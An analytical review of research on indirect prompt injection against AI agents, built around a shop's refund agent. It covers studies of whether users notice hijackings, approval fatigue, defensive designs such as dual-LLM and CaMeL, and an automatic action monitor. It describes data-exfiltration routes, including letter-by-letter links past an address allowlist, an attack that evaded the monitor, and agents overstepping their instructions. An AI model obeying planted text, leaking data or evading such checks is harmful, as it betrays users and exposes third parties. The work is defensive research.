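Li and colleagues explain the low rates by comparing agents with phishing. Someone who receives an unexpected email has some reason to ask whether it is safe, while someone who has given an agent a job mostly asks whether the job is done. The shop's employees might well distrust a stranger's message if they read it themselves. When they read the agent's summary instead, they are judging the work of a helper they chose and can't see the stranger's influence on it.

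Li and colleagues used participants' comments to identify six patterns of thinking that lead people to miss attacks. They emphasize "task-focused tunneling", or absorption in the task. One IT professional missed the risk alerts because of being "more focused on solving problems". Only 24 percent of the people who received the notice at the start said they had noticed it. Tunneling may not explain this figure, though, because people who routinely dismiss cookie banners might ignore such a notice even when they aren't busy.

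The other five patterns are easy to imagine at the shop. An employee checks the first few refunds, finds them correct and trusts the rest. The agent saves so much time that a known risk seems worth taking. An employee who sees a security warning may take it as a sign that the system is well made. People may also assume that an agent that does its job well must be safe. And after enough mornings without a problem, they stop checking.

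Li and colleagues argue that these patterns build on each other until users hand over their judgement entirely. This is plausible, but the quotations come from different people after a single short session, so they can't show anyone going through the whole sequence. The paper also doesn't report how many participants showed each pattern.

Some of the statistical support is circular. Participants who rated an agent's work as inconsistent with their expectations noticed 24 percent of attacks, compared with 7 percent for the rest, and the gap was similar between those with low and high trust in the agent during the task. But they gave these ratings after the task, in the same questionnaire that asked whether anything had seemed wrong, so noticing an attack could have caused the low ratings.

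The severity ratings are similarly weak evidence that participants knew which tasks were risky but failed to act on that knowledge. Participants rated the attack on the medical report the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3 percent of the time. But in the published questionnaire, the severity question comes with a description of the attack, so the ratings may show what participants thought once they knew about it.

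*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) has better evidence that people can know about a risk and not act on it. In this study, 15 professional software engineers answered interview questions and then used AI assistants for security-related programming tasks. None put security requirements in their first prompts, not even those who had just explained the relevant weaknesses to the interviewer.

### What the warnings changed

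Participants noticed more attacks when the warnings were stronger: 8.6 percent with the notice at the start, 20.0 percent (36 of 180) with a reminder beside every reply, and 25.0 percent (45 of 180) with an alert that interrupted them. The share they correctly identified rose from 2.7 percent with the notice to 17.2 percent with the alert. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning must interrupt people to be effective, but the difference in noticing between the reminder and the alert could easily be due to chance.

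It is also unclear how the researchers formed the groups. According to the method description, random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results are for groups of 183, 60 and 60. Random assignment with equal odds for each group would almost never produce such uneven groups. If the researchers assigned people some other way, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

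The alert helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. For cover letters, the share of attacks that people noticed rose from 6.3 percent with the notice to 40 percent with the alert, and for web searches it rose from 9.8 to 50 percent. It rose less for taxi fares, from 7.9 to 15 percent, and for email, from 9.3 to 15 percent. Each alert figure probably comes from about 20 people, so 15 percent is about three people. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a person can check a citation by opening it but can't find an email that the agent has deleted.

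Even with the alert, participants reported nothing unusual in three out of four encounters. A real product would probably do worse, because it would have to detect suspicious output without being told where the attacks were. False alarms would also lead people to dismiss the alert.

Some people who missed an attack trusted agents more afterward, especially if they had seen the reminders or alerts. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These users seem to have taken the warnings as evidence that the system was protecting them. Li and colleagues read the alert group's high ratings for pleasantness as a sign that users value being interrupted, but people in that group who missed every attack gave higher ratings than people who noticed one (4.59 against 3.96 out of 5).

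In another experiment, reported in *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT that they had altered to recommend MD5, an insecure cryptographic function. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts stopped participants from relying too much on the chatbot.

### Watching an agent work

Li's participants mostly judged what an agent had produced. Watching every step might give people a better chance of catching a hijacking. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of supervision in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using dark patterns, which are website designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. A typical example is a pre-ticked box that shares the customer's data. Dark patterns differ from prompt injections, but both let an outsider influence an agent through a page it visits.

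Tang and colleagues built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, and recruited 22 people. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised the other eight by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. They could pause a recording, let it play if they approved of what the agent was doing, or skip the rest if they disagreed.

Averaged over the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation 85 percent of the time when supervising an agent, compared with 72 percent when working alone. They did better when supervising on ten patterns, equally well on four and worse on two. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of the 16, which is correct only if the four ties count as improvements.

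The good result was partly due to Operator, which had avoided the most dark patterns of the six agents in the researchers' first tests and asked for confirmation before sensitive steps. Participants also tended to stop the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This protected them from manipulations they hadn't recognised. But participants lost nothing by skipping the rest of a recording, whereas the shop's employee would have to finish the job by hand after stopping the agent.

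People seemed to see less of the page when supervising an agent than when working alone. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66 percent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 percent of the tasks they did alone. With 176 tasks of each kind, that difference could be due to chance, but participants' comments also suggest that they saw less. One said of a product the agent had clicked on, "I did not even see other ones". Others looked only at the browser tab the agent had opened. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent was doing things, which used up attention they could have given to the page.

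Supervisors could see the dark patterns if they looked in the right place. But when an attacker hides an injection, supervisors can notice only the agent's resulting actions, and must recognise that those actions don't serve the task.

### Looking for errors on purpose

People may miss attacks because they aren't looking for anything wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide whether an agent's answers were right, so participants knew to look for errors. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent made the errors itself, with no attacker involved.

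In the opening study, participants ran several tasks at once with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists each of its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it guessed, and only three participants noticed. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

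The researchers then tested different summaries of the agent's work. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. Judging whether the steps seem reasonable is a poor way to detect hijacking, because an agent can open the right tickets in the right order and still pay a refund that an attacker requested.

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary list of steps, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent.

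The published averages show that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was four points higher with the new display only because participants rejected no correct answers, compared with two with the old one. When people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the old. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to this false confidence.

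Programmers had similar trouble with code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had explained that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed the error in just 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

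In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks, but often it couldn't have revealed the error. One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work probably would not. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the error, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

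More skilled programmers fixed more of the errors here. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li's results. A good programmer can find a mistake by comparing code with its requirements, but that skill doesn't help them discover that an agent has read a false guide.

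An attacker's change to the code could be harder to catch than these errors. Participants in this experiment had a list of requirements that the faulty code violated. A hijacked coding agent could meet every requirement and still add a backdoor.

### Whether practice makes people more careful

Li and colleagues propose using simulated attacks to train users in security, much as flight simulators train pilots. Their main evidence is that over 90 percent of one group said they would be more cautious with agents in future. In the introduction, they call this group "deceived users", which suggests people who fell for an attack. But the detailed results show that the group consists of people who had received the reminder or the alert and noticed an attack. By the study's own counts, they make up at most 69 of the 303 participants.

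These people said they would be more cautious, but the researchers didn't observe whether they were. They had also just taken part in a study that told them about hidden attacks, so "yes" was the obvious answer. Participants who noticed attacks had started out with less trust in AI than the others, and more of them had already seen it go wrong. Simulated attacks might still work well as training, but to test this, researchers would have to expose trained and untrained people to new attacks some weeks after the training and compare the results.

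Dissanayake and colleagues did measure behaviour. They gave participants three tasks, showed them how their solutions had performed, and then gave them three more. The share of hidden errors that participants fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent, and they understood the results better. Some of this improvement may be specific to the experiment, since one participant concluded from the feedback that there might be "a trap in the questions". Participants who missed errors were nearly as confident in the second round as in the first.

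The benefit of seeing an agent fail may be short-lived, since a single success afterward may be enough to make people relax. Some tasks contained an obvious error that made the automatic checks fail. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after one faultless task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

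The improvement between rounds depended on feedback from researchers who knew where the errors were. Users of agents rarely get such feedback. Ordinary use didn't have the same effect, since participants who often delegated work to AI agents fixed no more of the hidden errors than those who rarely did. The shop's employees could work with the agent for years without getting better at recognising a hijacking, because nobody tells them which refunds were fraudulent.

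### From the laboratory to daily use

Participants in these studies had little to lose. Li's participants were paid by the hour and handled fictional emails and illnesses that weren't their own. One of Dissanayake's programmers said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that more serious work would get more checking. An employee who has to answer for missing money might be more careful. People also know their own work better than a made-up scenario. A manager could recognise that the firm never writes to a certain address, which a stranger looking at the same inbox wouldn't know.

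Other differences make users less likely to notice a hijacked agent in daily use than in these studies. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants knew that they were looking for errors and spent about four minutes on each answer, and several said they wouldn't make such an effort in everyday life. Li's participants encountered a sabotaged agent in every task, whereas someone whose agent has worked as intended for months has much less reason to suspect it.

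In real use, people seem to check selectively. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of the coding agent's requests for permission, though most of these are probably harmless. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes experienced users who let the agent work for longer without approving each step but interrupt it more often when something looks unusual. This may catch ordinary mistakes efficiently, but it won't catch an attack that looks normal. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, much as Dissanayake's participants did.

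People can also discover an attack after the task ends, through its consequences. The shop's accountant might find a run of odd refunds at the end of the quarter. But if the agent leaks a customer's address and the customer later receives a fraudulent letter, the customer has no way to connect it with the shop's agent.

Nobody knows how these differences balance out, so 8.6 percent is a weak estimate of the share of attacks people notice at work. The exact figure matters less for whether users can learn from their own experience, because each user may face few successful attacks. In the earlier example, where an agent had about a 3 percent chance of being hijacked in a year, its user would face a successful attack about once in 33 years. A user who noticed 8.6 percent of these would notice one roughly every 390 years. A user who noticed half, as the programmers did with hidden errors in their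 second round, would still notice one only about every 65 years.

The most exposed agents in that example read 100,000 items a year, and one in every thousand contained an attack. An attack would succeed against such an agent about once every five years, and its user would notice one every 9 to 55 years, depending on which of the two rates applied. A company with hundreds of such agents could learn much faster if employees reported what they noticed and somebody investigated.

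## What the remedies tried so far say about the causes

Users learn very slowly from their own experience with hijacked agents, so something else would have to change how practitioners treat the danger. Each explanation for why practitioners underestimate it predicts that a different remedy will work.

| If practitioners discount indirect attacks because | This should change what they do | This should change little |
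|---|---|---|
| The hazard doesn't feel dangerous | Vivid accounts of attacks and victims | A dry list of who can write to the agent |
| They picture the attacker at the keyboard | Tracing who wrote each input | Alarming stories about injection in general |
| Other people bear the loss | Liability, purchasing rules, safe defaults | Better information about the danger |
| Precautions cost more than they save | Cheaper protection | Information, or liability for losses that really are small |

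Safe defaults provide little evidence about which explanation is right. A default protects everyone who leaves it unchanged, including people who have never thought about the attack, so it should reduce harm whatever causes practitioners to underestimate the risk. The choices people make freely are more informative.

### Developers who have heard of incidents

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that developers who knew of problems with agents were less careful than those who didn't. The survey asked how often people approved seven types of agent action without looking closely, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. Of the 147 developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type this way,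 compared with 43 percent of the 46 who knew of none. This is the opposite of what we would expect if indirect injection simply felt too harmless to developers.

Wu and colleagues found that the odds of approving actions without close review were 2.8 times as high among people who knew of incidents as among those who did not. They adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. But careless users may also run into more incidents themselves, which would produce the same pattern. The question about incidents also covered undramatic problems, such as passwords left in generated code, so it is only a weak test of how a vivid story would affect people.

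The survey also found no significant link between developers' concerns and their safeguards in any of 80 comparisons, though more worried developers in the sample were more likely to remove sensitive details from their prompts. With 203 respondents, the survey could have missed a weak link but probably not a strong one.

Willison thinks people may not take the risk seriously until someone steals millions of dollars, and he predicted a disaster of this kind for coding agents in 2026. Such an event would increase practitioners' dread, but it would also raise their estimates of how likely and how large a loss would be. Greater caution afterward would therefore fit the expected-loss argument too.

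### Two rules for recognising a dangerous agent

The remedy for a faulty mental model is a rule that makes developers consider who can write to the agent. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposes that an agent should never combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He also describes a version of the faulty mental model in which developers confuse injection with jailbreaking, where users talk a chatbot into saying something forbidden. These developers often ignore injection because they think it would embarrass only the model's vendor.

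The shop's support agent meets all three conditions, and Willison considers the agent's means of sending data out usually the easiest to remove. Restricting the agent to standard replies wouldn't be enough, because it also opens the courier's tracking pages, and a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. The shop would also have to let the agent open only pages on the courier's site.

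It can be hard to recognise all the ways an agent could leak data. In July 2026 Willison described an attack in which a web page got Claude to reveal a user's name by following links that spelled it out one letter at a time. Anthropic had restricted which addresses Claude could open, but allowed links on pages Claude had already fetched. Anthropic has since removed that exception.

The trifecta is a rule about stolen data, so an agent that passes it could still pay a fraudulent refund. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both kinds of harm. It lets an agent have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check. The shop has three ways to comply:

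| Property removed | What the shop's agent would do | What the shop would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Work only from text that employees wrote | Automatic handling of tickets, the agent's main job |
| Sensitive systems and private data | Sort and summarise tickets | Order checks and refunds |
| Changes and outside communication | Draft replies and suggest refunds | An employee's time to approve each one |

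The last option is the most useful, but in the earlier example approving every refund cost more than the fraud it could prevent. An ordinary program could do part of the checking by comparing each refund with the order's price and delivery record. It would stop refunds for parcels that never existed, but not for parcels that arrived intact.

Both rules depend on a judgement that developers may get wrong. A developer who thinks of the ticket database as the shop's own data will count two properties and consider the agent safe. To apply the rule correctly, the developer must first ask who wrote the tickets. Meta's example of an internal coding agent deals with this by filtering data according to author. Neither Willison nor Meta reports testing whether developers who learn the rule judge agents more accurately or build safer ones.

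Practitioners seem to judge requests mainly by what the agent would do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 98.1 percent were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 76.6 percent looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This caution limits the damage from an agent's own mistakes, but indirect attacks reach the agent through what it reads.

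An attacker still needs the agent to act, and careful users might stop it at that point. Two-thirds of the respondents were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. That habit could block a planted instruction even if they had never heard of injection, but it works less well when the harmful step looks routine. In Wu's survey, developers most often skipped close review when approving access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36 percent). Such access can bring in an attack and send out data.

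### Designs that limit what planted text can do

A developer can also build an agent so that its safety depends less on recognising attacks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees, all of which make the agent less flexible.

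The simplest design is the action-selector, in which the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. An employee could tell the shop's agent to open the next ticket, and the agent would open it without reading it. No ticket could hijack this agent, but the agent also couldn't judge a complaint.

In plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then write to the boss's address. A planted calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, though it can change the content of the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this restriction to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because its choice of actions rarely needs to depend on what strangers write. The shop's agent, however,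 has to read a ticket to decide whether to pay a refund, so a plan that settled the refund beforehand would be useless.

The dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, suits the shop better. A privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. For the shop, it could work like this:

1. The privileged model receives the employee's request and asks the quarantined model to classify each ticket.
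2. The quarantined model reads a ticket and must return one of four labels: damaged, late, missing or other.
3. An ordinary program rejects any other output, checks that the order belongs to the sender and looks up the price.
4. The privileged model receives the label and the checked order details, and decides whether to request a refund.

A planted instruction can now only change the label on the attacker's own ticket, which a customer could also do by lying. The restriction makes the agent less flexible. An unusual complaint gets the label "other" and goes to an employee, and the agent can't write a reply that responds to the customer's story. If the quarantined model drafted such replies, an attacker could influence their wording, even though the privileged model never read them.

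CaMeL is a working system based on the dual LLM design, and researchers disagree about how much it reduces an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss "comparatively modest". In tests reported in *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a competing defence, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only about 30 percent of ordinary tasks. Those tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model that may have planned poorly without seeing the data.

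CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents another competing defence, reports that CaMeL took 165 seconds per task on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 11 seconds without a defence. That delay might not matter to a shop that clears its queue overnight, but it would to a programmer waiting for an answer.

If cost is the main obstacle, cheaper designs should spread. *CapLite* (2026) describes one for small models that matched CaMeL's usefulness under attack at 5.5 times lower cost. No attacks succeeded against it, compared with 20 of 13,935 against CaMeL. Three less strict defences completed 6 to 12 percentage points more of the tasks but let through 214 to 676 attacks. These results show that strict protection can become cheaper, but they don't show whether developers will then adopt it.

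Many defences also require changes to an existing agent. Wang and colleagues found that developers could add 22 of 41 defences as a separate component. Others required a different prompt structure or a different model. A developer comparing defences would have to include this work, which tests of speed and success rates don't measure.

### Why people stop reading approval prompts

Approval prompts are supposed to let a person stop a bad action before it happens. Claude Code originally asked before every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and the company later reported 97 percent. Neither rate proves carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless.

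To find out whether people were checking, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, although people who got through that many prompts may have been hastier from the start.

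The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so their approvals don't show that they misjudged the danger. Users' behavior on their own computers is better evidence. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. These users would bear much of the damage themselves, so externalities don't explain their choice well.

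Turning the prompts off could still make sense. A programmer who answers 200 prompts a day at five seconds each would spend about 69 hours on them over 250 working days, worth about $4,200 at $60 an hour. If the programmer catches 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, as the testers did, the prompts save more than that only if all the dangerous commands together would otherwise cost more than about $31,000 a year. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that constant clicking "defeats the point of being faster". A third of the survey's respondents said they had become less careful with requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default.

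People review some things an agent shows them more carefully than others. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Many of those rejections were probably about how to do the work rather than safety, but they suggest that people read when there is something worth judging. Plans also appear less often than permission prompts and cover more. But if the agent shows its plan before it reads the attacker's text, a careful user will approve a harmless plan and the agent will be hijacked later.

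Careful code review doesn't carry over to actions either. Among the developers in Wu's survey who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, even though a leak might show up only in the agent's actions.

Letting users write their own rules may not help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who approved each action separately blocked 60 percent of the actions that overreached. Another group, which first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, blocked 40 percent.

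The rules failed mainly because people put off deciding what to allow. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. They may have felt that the rules had already protected them, but Yan didn't test this. Yan also placed some later participants directly in the group with rules, so assignment wasn't fully random. The agent overstepped on its own, without an attacker.

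Yan's participants blocked far more bad actions than Anthropic's testers did, even with the less effective rules. Yan's experiment used at most 18 prompts, written in plain language, and bad actions were common. Prompts may therefore work better when they are few and easy to understand, though the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

### Making an automatic check the default

Anthropic responded to habitual approval by replacing most of the prompts. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the new setting in March as an option. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and Anthropic stopped charging those customers for the extra computation. Anthropic initially left it optional for large organisations so that their administrators could review the change.

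Auto mode has two layers. One scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempted hijacking. The other is a model that reviews the agent's proposed actions, except routine ones such as reading files. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the text the agent retrieved, so instructions planted in that text can't influence it directly. If a ticket contained an instruction to send out a customer's address, this second model would see only that the shop's agent was trying to send an address the employee hadn't mentioned.

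The automatic check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6 percent. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of Claude overstepping its instructions, the check missed 17 percent. Anthropic warned then that auto mode could be a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action.

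Anthropic also reports fewer serious harms in real use with auto mode than with manual approval. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. But users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work they were doing.

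The evidence on indirect injection is harder to interpret. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks worked on three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average even without auto mode's check, so the test can show almost nothing about what auto mode adds. The comparison is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when it had full access and 5.83 percent of the time with Codex's own automatic review, a reduction of about two-thirds.

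In August 2026 Willison agreed that automatic review was better than constant requests for approval but wanted more independent evidence on prompt injection. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported that an outside researcher had found an attack that usually got past auto mode, though it was not a classic prompt injection. Willison and the researcher both recommend running agents in an isolated environment, which limits what a successful attack can reach.

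Vendors don't make every protection the default. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests that could carry stolen data. It is optional, and OpenAI's security chief said it wasn't meant for everyone because it makes the product less useful. This fits the argument that people adopt protection only when they give up little for it. It also fits the externality explanation, since users who leave it off bear most of the loss from a leak, while OpenAI would lose customers if it made the product less useful.

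Some advice also leaves the security work to the companies that deploy agents. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to check whom an agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted limits. Such advice doesn't change who pays for a failure, so it can't test the externality explanation the way liability or a purchasing rule could.

Defaults can improve software without changing developers' judgement. In an experiment with 400 AI-built web applications, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) found that adding one fixed paragraph of security requirements to the prompt reduced reported flaws by about a third. The improvement came from the coding tools following better instructions, and a company could include that paragraph in every project by default. The experiment didn't cover injection.

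Safe defaults may make indirect attacks harder to learn about. If auto mode blocks an attack and the agent finishes the task another way, the user may never know that a web page contained an attack. The user might then reasonably trust the agent more, but might also give it access to more private data or use it with a tool without that check. In Wu's survey, developers who gave agents more independence did not use more safeguards. Anthropic announced its new default a week before the change took effect, so its data can't show how the change affected the access people grant.
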